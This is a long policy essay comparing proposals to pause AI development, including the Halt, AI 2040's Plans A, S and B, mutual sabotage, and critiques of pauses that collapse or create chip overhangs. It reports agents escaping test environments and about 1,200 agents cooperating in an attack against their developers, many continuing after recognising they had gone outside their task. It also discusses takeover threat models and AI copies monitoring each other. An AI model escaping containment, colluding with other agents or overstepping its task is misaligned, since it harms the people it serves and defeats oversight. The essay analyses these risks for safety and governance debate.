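Barnett and Scher start with the means to stop AI development, which they call the Off Switch. They leave open who would control it, and mention the American government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of countries as candidates. It could have several settings, from shutting down a single project to a worldwide moratorium. A minimal version might work only inside the United States. Deciding when to use it would be difficult because false alarms would be expensive and acting too late could be fatal.

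A Halt could have three stages. If an emergency triggers it, such as an AI system escaping from its developer, the first stage is containing that emergency. The second is a pause of months to years, during which governments use their control over chips to stop dangerous work and build the institutions needed for a longer pause. The third is a moratorium that might last decades. It would have to cover every dangerous activity, potentially including later training and deployment as well as pretraining.

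The United States might halt first and use its lead to negotiate with China. Barnett and Scher think this would buy time and show that America takes the danger seriously, but that it works only if the lead is large enough. Otherwise both countries have to stop together. Kokotajlo has moved towards a similar view and now wishes *AI 2040* had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. He thinks Chinese negotiators would find the request more convincing, and the safety benefits would begin immediately.

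Barnett and Scher mostly leave open what happens once there is enough confidence in safety to end the Halt, though they mention a single international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. They list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of their proposal.

They also admit that the historical precedents are weak. Countries have banned biological weapons and phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but those technologies offered only modest short-term benefits. Governments would have to stop AI when it was extremely valuable, and the same data centres can do both dangerous and harmless work.

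### Plan S and a limit on computing power

Plan S, the shutdown in *AI 2040*, is close to the Halt but much less detailed. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the scenario's authors says he gave the alternative plans less detail and left their endings ambiguous, and another says Plan S is a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

A commenter who had worked on the scenario for months prefers either a shutdown of more than 25 years or a variant called Plan A*, in which governments severely restrict the supply of computing power but let developers keep improving their methods. Methods would improve more slowly because researchers need computing power for experiments. The commenter thinks the restriction alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds.

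Kokotajlo would be happy with a version that bans new data centres. It offers protection if regulators are too permissive, because a mistake would play out more slowly with less computing power. But he prefers the original, partly because governments can destroy chips but nobody can uninvent a method. He also suspects that new methods cause much of the misalignment risk, because they can break existing safety techniques, while running more copies of a familiar kind of model is only slightly more dangerous.

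His third reason is that developers can use spare computing power for safety. Suppose researchers find an alignment technique that works well but needs ten times as much computing power. If the supply grows tenfold in a year or two, developers can adopt the technique and soon return to their earlier pace. If the supply is fixed, adopting it slows them down tenfold, and they will be tempted to skip it.

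Another commenter objects that Plan A does too little to restrict knowledge. If someone published a much more efficient learning method, people might build superintelligence on modest hardware, and inspecting large data centres would no longer help. The commenter would limit advanced AI research to people with security clearances and punish them for sharing it, as the United States has done with some military technology. One of the scenario's authors replies that this would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe, though he is open to it if there is enough political will. A third participant points out that if the American and Chinese governments shared such a method in secret, each could use it without the other knowing.

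Deciding whether to publish research is difficult in any long pause, because publishing helps outsiders find mistakes but also spreads the methods that would eventually make the pause impossible to enforce.

### How long a deal can last

The main argument for Plan A over Plan S is that a shutdown wouldn't last forever. Kokotajlo says he might switch to something much more like Plan S if he became convinced that countries could make stable deals lasting decades.

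The earlier worked example can show how much depends on this. In that example, careful developers have a 25% chance of failure after a ten-year pause, and by the same formula a 13% chance after a thirty-year one. Suppose that if the deal collapses before then, their chance of failure is 57.5%, the same as without a pause. The overall chance of failure is then:

| Chance of collapse each year | Ten-year deal | Thirty-year deal |
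|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 28% | 25% |
| **3%** | 34% | 40% |

The longer deal is better if the yearly chance of collapse is below about 1.5%, and the shorter one is better above that. Nobody can estimate the stability of an unprecedented treaty that precisely, so two people who agree completely about AI could still disagree about which deal is safer.

The example also leaves out that research during a halt may carry over less well to dangerous systems, and that the stronger systems built during a slowdown could cause a disaster while the deal is still in force.

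Improving technology makes long agreements harder to maintain. Alexander points out that chips and methods improve every year, so a system that once needed a huge data centre might eventually need only the hardware of a university department. Governments could then no longer rule out secret projects. He thinks they could slow this progress with little sacrifice, but stopping it might require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. Barnett and Scher acknowledge the same trend. A halt that also restricted research into better methods would delay the problem for longer, but countries would have to do more to enforce it.

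The benefits of AI could also affect how long a deal lasts. Under Plan A, people get cheap goods, new medicines and a growing income while they wait, so they have something to lose if the deal breaks down. Under a halt, they would give up most of those benefits for a generation. But Plan A also puts nearly everyone out of work within about a decade, and nobody knows how voters would respond.

### Whether expert-level systems are already too dangerous

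Kokotajlo expects AI systems around human level to be strong enough to transform the economy but weak enough for people to control with fairly ordinary techniques. If he is right, the world can get most of the benefits of AI without much of the danger.

One objection is that "human-level" describes a single copy. Plan A would run up to billions of copies, potentially thinking a hundred times as fast as people, and together they could do far more than any group of human experts. The Hugging Face attack showed that about 1,200 much weaker agents could find each other and cooperate against their developers' wishes. By the late 2030s, the systems would be doing most paid work, so switching them all off would stop much of the economy, and governments would find it hard to react to an ambiguous warning.

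The number of copies may matter less if they can't act together. Copies from different companies and countries would monitor each other, and a plot would have to include or deceive them all. This defence is plausible but unproven, and it depends on the systems not sharing an aim that leads them to cooperate. Under a halt, no one builds the systems, so the defence isn't needed.

The opposite objection is that people would learn too little during a halt. Maxwell Tabarrok, whom thezvi quotes at length, asks what anyone could have learned about making Anthropic's Mythos safe if AI development had paused in 2023. He argues that safety research has advanced alongside capability, and he opposes large sacrifices to gain time when nobody can say what the time is for. Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2040*, replied that Plan A recommends scaling quickly to the level of top human experts and pausing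 only then.

Larsen's reply to Tabarrok defends only Plan A. Supporters of a halt have to argue that researchers can make progress with existing systems or with theory, or that stronger systems are too dangerous to build, however much people would learn from them. Barnett and Scher would use a halt to understand how AI systems work, which researchers can study in existing models.

*AI 2040* says the most likely way for Plan A to fail is that a regulator wrongly approves a dangerous system. Kokotajlo expects this mistake, if it happens at all, to come early in the deal, when scientists and regulators have had the least time to learn. A halt postpones the approval decision until the halt ends. By then regulators might have decades of research to draw on, but no recent experience with increasingly powerful systems.

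Plan A therefore makes sense only if, as thezvi says, alignment is hard enough that the world needs the plan but easy enough to solve before the deal falls apart. To anyone who thinks alignment is far beyond current science, ten years with expert-level AI looks both dangerous and too short.

### What the extra decades would be for

A longer pause is more useful if people will be better at solving alignment later. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests using the time to make people more intelligent, through genetics or other technology. The commenter thinks alignment may be so far beyond present abilities that today's researchers can't plan the work properly. On this view, humanity should put off an irreversible decision until it can think more clearly, as a sensible person would when drunk or exhausted.

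One of the scenario's authors is less enthusiastic about enhancement, because a few extraordinarily clever people might use their talents to build superintelligence faster, and some enhancements might harm the mind. The commenter replies that most enhanced people would probably want to stop anyone who was racing, and that a population three standard deviations more intelligent would have options nobody can see today. The average person in that population would be about as intelligent as the top 0.1% are now.

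The author agrees that this would be a much bigger change than producing a few geniuses, but thinks it is almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely even within 60. Most people find the technology strange or repugnant, and the first enhanced children would have to grow up before others followed. If the author is right, a pause of 15 to 30 years would end before the main benefit arrived.

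The same author mentions some improvements that might come sooner, including better public reasoning, lie detectors that anyone can inspect, monitoring that protects privacy, and a rule that developers must prove their systems safe before building them. These would help with any plan, and a shorter deal would leave time for at least some of them. The case for waiting several decades therefore depends mostly on how hard alignment is. If a decade of research by expert-level AI would be enough to solve it, waiting longer adds little except the risk that the deal collapses.

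### Whether China would accept second place

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project thinks China could plausibly agree to Plan A. China shares America's fears about rapid change and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. But Kokotajlo says the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout the scenario, so America could run more copies of its best models even though China's would be equally capable.

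That difference matters because, under Plan A, copies of AI do much of the work. Yishan, one of the critics thezvi discusses, believes China would accept equality with America but not a deal that made American superiority permanent. Another critic adds that America would insist on staying ahead. If both critics are right, no deal would be acceptable to both countries.

thezvi thinks a deal would be difficult at best, and that even a wise American government couldn't offer equality without getting a lot in return. But he points out that countries have often made agreements that looked impossible until the need became great enough. Both would gain a great deal by avoiding a race that could kill everyone, and they could trade concessions in other areas, such as their shares of the world's robots.

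China's position also depends on what it expects without a deal. Permanent second place is less attractive than parity, but it may be better than losing a race to an American superintelligence. That argument would weaken if Chinese developers caught up, though China would then find a tie easier to accept. A halt avoids the question of who runs more AI systems in the 2030s, but America would still have more chips when development restarted.

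### What happened in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

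Later that month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The incident channel could help in an emergency like the one in the first stage of a Halt, but neither government agreed to any limits.

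President Trump has rejected a slowdown. On September 29 he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). The same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It might make companies somewhat more careful, but it doesn't slow them down.

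Company leaders went further in November, when Anthropic delayed its next model and OpenAI's leaders proposed a future rule with flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans. Such a rule would partly resemble Plan A's shared limit. But Amodei, the executive who argues most prominently for pacing, rejected a halt across the whole field.

By the start of December, companies and governments had begun to discuss the pace of AI but had put none of Plan A's main steps in place. They had no joint record of where the chips were, no mutual inspection and no shared limit. Kokotajlo thinks total research transparency is probably the least likely part of his plan, and Anthropic's decision to withhold much of METR's evidence shows how strongly companies resist it.

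Trump's refusal is weaker evidence against the scenario than it might seem, because *AI 2040* has the next president make the deal in 2029. Kokotajlo argues that people in Washington understand what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible after AI has changed the world. One commentator quoted by thezvi expects events to make many of the reactions to Plan A outdated, as they would have done to any opinion in January 2020 on the chances of Trump's Covid unemployment benefits. The comparison shows that politics can change quickly in a crisis, but a crisis could just as easily push governments towards racing.

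Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that both sides of the debate agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. People who doubt that AI will be so disruptive could agree because they expect these events never to happen. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since developers have already passed several supposed red lines with little hesitation.

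Many opponents of Plan A don't believe the danger is real. thezvi himself thinks the plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050, because the restrictions would be expensive and the danger imaginary. The technology writer Ramez Naam considers the danger made up and calls the restrictions a recipe for authoritarianism. Kokotajlo replies that Plan A would make a dictatorship less likely, because it prevents any company or president from gaining sole control of the strongest AI. People who don't expect superintelligence have little reason to accept that argument, so better monitoring technology alone won't persuade them.

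### How likely, how fast and with how much warning

80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. Greenblatt's estimate of 7% for his own version of Plan A covers only AI takeover. Both figures are judgements by people who helped to write *AI 2040*, and the pause alone doesn't explain the gap between these figures and the estimates for a race.

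The authors' 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens is provisional. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. Greenblatt also thinks the plan is unlikely, but expects a partial version to help, because verification and strong transparency would provide much of the benefit on their own.

Kokotajlo's team has played about ten tabletop games that began with an informal agreement on something like Plan A. These went much better on average than the games that began with a race, but some still ended in disaster. In one, developers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader. Preventing that outcome would have taken different safeguards from those that prevent misalignment.

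If a pause holds, the chance of an AI takeover should be lower while development is stopped, because nobody is building systems strong enough to attempt one. The risk returns when development restarts, and its size then depends on what researchers have learned and whether the people in charge wait for good evidence.

A failure would probably come later in this class than in the others, but Plan A doesn't guarantee ten safe years. A mistaken approval could cause a disaster in the early 2030s, soon after the limit began to rise. A failure after 2040 could unfold very quickly, because takeoff would start with far more computing power and AI researchers than exist today. Under a halt, the danger might be decades away, but the halt itself wouldn't slow the takeoff that followed.

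Warning time should be longest here. Published research gives thousands of outsiders a chance to notice a problem, and a developer can spend months investigating one without losing its place to a rival. The other country can see the problem too, but if the responsible regulator does nothing, that country can only argue, bargain or threaten. A halt produces fewer warnings because there are no new systems to misbehave, so the first signs of a new kind of failure might appear only after development restarts.

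## A pause that is partial, imposed or broken

Plan A's designers are far from sure that it would last. One of them estimates about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or degrade significantly before 2040. A pause might also leave out some countries or some kinds of research, or exist only because states threaten to attack each other's data centres. Any of these pauses could delay dangerous AI for a few years and still end with careless developers in the lead. In the worst cases, a misalignment failure becomes more likely than if nobody had paused.

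### Belrose's argument that a pause would backfire

In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, the researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would add to the danger. Her argument has four main premises:

1. Chips and methods pile up unused during a pause, which creates an overhang.
2. When the pause ends, developers use the overhang all at once, and capability jumps.
3. Sudden jumps carry most of the risk, because people can't find and fix problems in systems of intermediate strength.
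4. Alignment research makes little progress without new models to study, so developers would be no better prepared for the jump.

A critic replied that nobody was proposing to stop for a while and then remove all limits. He wanted national rules first, then a moratorium leading to permanent international regulation. Belrose answered that the critic couldn't assume the regulation would follow just because he called the pause a stopgap.

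She also opposed an effective worldwide pause, because she thought it would very likely need a global government. She put the chance of tyranny in that case at roughly 30–40%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at only 1–2%. Anyone who accepts those estimates will oppose a long global pause whether or not it creates an overhang.

No pause of the whole frontier has happened since, so the first premise has had no direct test. Whether it holds depends on what the pause covers. Amodei expects smaller-scale research to make up some of the time Anthropic loses by delaying its next model, which would be a small overhang of methods. An overhang of chips is less certain. Companies buy chips because better models bring in money, so a long ban on better models might also reduce how many chips they buy.

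The second premise is plausible, but some research steps can't be rushed, so the increase would be fast rather than sudden. Progress without a pause hasn't been steady either. If METR is right, Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks roughly doubled.

The incidents of 2026 partly support the third premise. Agents broke out of their test environments while they were still too weak to take over, which is the kind of early lesson Belrose hoped gradual progress would provide. But gradual progress helps only developers who act on what they learn, and earlier warnings at OpenAI didn't prevent the Hugging Face attack.

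To support the fourth premise, Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. She thought their theoretical work had achieved very little, and she expected a pause to bring back that "winter". She was probably right that a pause in 2023 would have held researchers back a lot, since nobody could have used GPT-4 to study how 1,200 agents organise an attack. A pause today would leave them with far more to work on. For example, OpenAI's escape tests during its September stop needed only existing agents, although the tests improved containment more than alignment.

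Belrose's argument is strongest against a pause that stops only large training runs, ends on a fixed date and does not restrict chips. The 2023 open letter asked for a similar pause, though the six months it proposed would have created only a small overhang.

### Karnofsky's partial pauses

Karnofsky took a more mixed view in the same year. If everyone had shared his beliefs, he would have wanted a worldwide pause on stronger models, the most relevant hardware and research into better methods. But he worried that campaigning for one might produce something much weaker.

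| Partial pause | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| **Some countries join and others don't** | Many researchers move to countries that still allow the work |
| **A temporary ban covers only large training runs** | Methods and chips keep improving, and progress after the ban is much faster than before |
| **The rules have many loopholes** | Compliance depends on honour, so the people most worried about AI leave the field and the least worried race ahead |
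| **There are no rules, or they cover releasing models but not training them** | Worried people leave for the same reason |

A ban on large training runs could fail before its official end. Developers might improve models in ways the rules don't cover, or regulators might accept safety measures that look good but aren't enough. The public might also decide that the people who called for the ban had raised a false alarm, which would make a second pause harder to arrange.

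Karnofsky compared two hypothetical American pauses. In the first, Congress bans training above the current frontier until there is a convincing scientific way to limit the risk, and the public broadly supports the ban. He thought this would probably be good even with weak enforcement, no foreign participation and no limits on hardware, because it would show other countries how seriously America took the danger. In the second, which he thought would be bad, a president orders a pause that is patchily enforced and that the next president will probably cancel. He had little confidence in either judgement, but the comparison suggests that lasting political support matters more than how much a pause covers at the start.

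### Barnett's case against a pause with no end date

In 2023, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) argued that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good, though he was unsure about short pauses. He defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions with no fixed end that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, and he put the chance of one at 10–50%.

Some moratoriums end quickly, as the 1974 pause in research on recombinant DNA did, but others become bans. Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett expected an AI pause to become a ban too, because nobody can prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions. The overhang would also make people more reluctant to lift a pause the longer it lasted, because they would expect a larger jump at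 the end of it.

He then argued that enforcement would become oppressive as AI got cheaper to train. The price of computing power had long halved every two to three years. In computer vision, the computing power needed for a given result had halved about every nine months. If both trends continued, a training run that cost $1 billion would cost roughly $6,000 ten years later. Governments would then have to watch almost everyone, and Barnett thought only a global police state could do that for more than a few decades.

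But a pause would probably slow both trends. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimates that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing power, which a pause could restrict. Another participant in the 2023 debate thought governments would almost certainly drop a pause before accepting totalitarianism to maintain it. If so, Barnett's argument gives more reason to expect broken pauses than police states, and broken pauses are more relevant to misalignment.

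Barnett also doubted that the danger was great enough to justify a pause. He argued that GPT-4 already seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, and he expected that commercial pressure would make AI systems unusually kind and patient. The Hugging Face attack weakens that argument, because many of the agents recognised that they were acting outside their task and carried on.

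### When careless developers come out in front

If careful companies obey a weak rule while careless ones get around it, or if worried researchers resign, a pause will end with less careful developers in the lead than when it began.

In the earlier invented example, careful developers without a pause had half a year and failed 57.5% of the time. Careless developers get a tenth as much done per year, so they would need five years to reach the same failure rate. If only a tenth of the research on weaker systems carried over to dangerous ones, they would need about 45 years. A short pause that replaces a careful leader with a careless one is therefore worse than no pause. If careless developers would have led anyway, even a short pause helps slightly, as long as the race afterwards is no faster.

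### Pauses that states impose on each other

In MIRI's Threat of Sabotage scenario, great powers hold back only because their rivals might attack their AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) call a similar situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries aggressively to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his coauthors think sabotage is easy enough that the AI superpowers are already in this position.

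Supporters of the idea recommend that governments make the threat more reliable by building up their capacity for sabotage, preparing attack plans and telling rivals in advance how they would escalate. They hope this would slow development, give alignment researchers more time and stop any single country from dominating.

A threat to sabotage a state's project can fail to deter it even when each part of the threat looks fairly reliable. Suppose the state would gain as much from success as it would lose from sabotage. The threat then deters it only if it expects a more than 50% chance of being stopped. If, to use invented numbers, its rival has an 80% chance of noticing the project in time, an 80% chance of being able to do enough damage and a 70% chance of being willing to attack, the chance of being stopped is only about 45%, and the state would go ahead.

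The standoff is stable while AI projects are easy to see and hard to protect, and while each side knows what would provoke an attack. It would weaken if data centres were hidden or heavily defended, if a new method needed few chips, or if a leader stopped believing in the danger or feared that an attack would start a war. The line between ordinary commercial progress and a bid for dominance is also unclear, so one side might attack over something the other considered harmless.

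Even a stable standoff does little to make developers careful. A project that fears sabotage has reason to spend money on secrecy and defence, and secrecy keeps outside researchers from finding its mistakes. A project that expects an attack soon may rush to finish before it happens.

Plan B of *AI 2040* is more one-sided. After China and Russia refuse to join an American-led coalition, the president declares that no rival will reach superintelligence first and puts all American AI development under presidential control. Cyberattacks on data centres and chip factories lead to physical strikes. By 2031 analysts expect China to reach superintelligence within the year, and the president has to choose between war and letting America's own broadly superhuman AI take over. *AI 2040* advises rejecting both and changing to a better plan. It rates Plan B as worse than Plan A or Plan S even if America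 carries it out well. If America carries it out badly, *AI 2040* expects Plan B to turn into Plan D, the full-speed race, with much less trust between the two countries than before.

### Stockpiled chips

Plan A avoids most of these problems while the deal holds, but Tom Davidson thinks it creates a large overhang. In *Plan A's Problem with Dry Tinder*, he compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

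In Plan A, progress in software largely stops around 2030, but computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway takeoff about five times as fast. The takeoff would therefore be about 25 times as fast if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would last two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More countries and companies would also own enough chips to start a takeoff. Companies have to publish new methods, so a cheater could immediately use those that regulators had banned.

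A commenter objects to the one-day figure because extra chips don't speed up an experiment that takes a week to produce a result, and developers would have to get around nearly every such delay at once. The objection is weaker for the two-week figure, which would still be alarmingly fast.

*AI 2040* addresses this problem with a plan that 80,000 Hours describes as "keeping the whole thing reversible". Under this plan, America puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can easily destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also stop working unless the other keeps sending them an encrypted message. A country that breaks the deal should therefore lose the chips it needs to benefit from breaking it.

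Davidson says this could fail in several ways. The victim might need days to detect the violation, and by then the takeoff could be over or the cheater could have copied its best model elsewhere. The cheater might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend its data centres.

He worries most that the victim of cheating would choose not to act. If America cheated, fear of retaliation could stop China from destroying American data centres, just as it deters nuclear attacks, because America would then destroy China's. To prevent rapid rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China's computing power would also drop from about half of America's to about a tenth, because the chips that each country keeps in storage would survive and America has far more of them.

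It may be hard to get China to accept this arrangement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the Communist Party considers technological self-reliance essential to the security of its rule. Relying on data centres in Canada that need America's permission to run is close to the opposite of self-reliance.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would give AI systems the power to start an attack before anyone had solved alignment.

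He leans towards a different kind of slowdown, which would ban new chips and let methods improve slowly. No stockpile would build up, so a collapse would be less dangerous. But developers might adopt more efficient models whose reasoning people can't read, and secret projects can copy methods more easily than obtain chips. He isn't sure which version is safer, and he supports the basic idea of Plan A.

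A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would go further and destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. If the deal then collapsed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, and governments could use that time to agree on a new pause. One of the scenario's authors thinks this might be as good as Plan A or better. His main concern is that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be much more powerful in a world with few other chips. The commenter replied that chips mostly wear out after about five years and that spies would probably find the project.

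### Secret projects and collapsing deals

*AI 2040* estimates around a 10% chance that a secret project would develop AI better than top human experts undetected before 2040. Such a project would have at most about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. Monitoring would also make it hard for the project to use the permitted expert-level systems for its research. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a project using only hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach a runaway takeoff.

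These estimates assume that nobody discovers a method that needs far less computing power. The authors consider that unlikely because people have long tried to imitate the brain without success. But their plan would put millions of expert-level AI systems to work on research, so past failures may be a poor guide.

The 50% chance that the deal dissolves or degrades is a much larger concern. Spread over the eleven years from 2029 to 2040, it is about 6% a year, well above the roughly 1.5% at which a ten-year deal became safer than a thirty-year one in the earlier example. The authors' own estimate therefore supports their preference for a shorter deal, unless a stricter deal would be much more stable.

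A deal can also weaken without any country leaving it. The commenter who wants to destroy chip factories imagines that India's lenient regulator approves a new training method without publishing enough detail. American officials notice that the resulting model seems smarter, but they are understaffed and busy with other complaints. By the time they raise it, European and American companies have probably copied the method. Signs of scheming appear a month later, and the president has to persuade other leaders to give up something their companies already use. The commenter doubts that regulating methods in this way could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

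### What a collapse does to the risk

In the invented example, careful developers had a 25% chance of failure after a ten-year pause. If the pause collapsed after three years and they immediately built dangerous AI, their chance of failure would be 38%. If the pause had a 50% chance of collapsing this way, the overall chance of failure would be about 32%, still far below the 57.5% without a pause.

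That calculation counts all the research done during the pause and ignores any faster race afterwards. The cases below instead assume that only a tenth of the research on weaker systems carries over to dangerous ones, and that developers normally spend their last half-year working with dangerous systems. In the worst case, stockpiled chips shorten that half-year to a week without speeding up alignment research.

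| | Chance of failure with careful developers |
|---|---|
| **No pause** | 57.5% |
| **The pause lasts ten years** | 46% |
| **It collapses after three years, and the race runs at normal speed** | 53% |
| **It collapses after three years, and the race is 25 times as fast** | 64% |

A pause that collapses into the faster race can be worse than no pause. If every collapse led to that race, attempting a pause would lower the overall risk only if the chance of collapse were below about 63%. At the paper's figure of 50%, the overall risk would be about 55%, slightly lower than without a pause. If the extra chips sped up alignment research as much as they sped up the race, the faster race would be no more dangerous than the normal one. But if careless developers took the lead when the deal collapsed, the chance of failure would be 63% even at normal speed.

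### How likely, how fast and with how much warning

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of loss of control under Threat of Sabotage as medium, assuming that the threats work. Once a pause fails, the risk depends mostly on who is leading and how many chips they have. If the pause only delayed a careless race, the risk is probably somewhat lower than without a pause, because researchers had more time. If it drove out careful people or left a large stockpile of chips, the risk could be higher than in any of the other classes.

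A failure would probably come later than in an uninterrupted race, but it could unfold much faster. Its date depends on when the pause breaks. In *AI 2040*, the pause could break any time after 2029, and each year of chip production before then would shorten the takeoff that followed.

People might get clear political warnings, such as a country expelling inspectors or moving troops towards its data centres, but they would have much less time to respond to signs of misalignment. A two-week takeoff could be over before investigators had finished examining a single incident. Threats of sabotage would make those signs harder to interpret, because a government whose AI system began to misbehave might blame foreign hackers.
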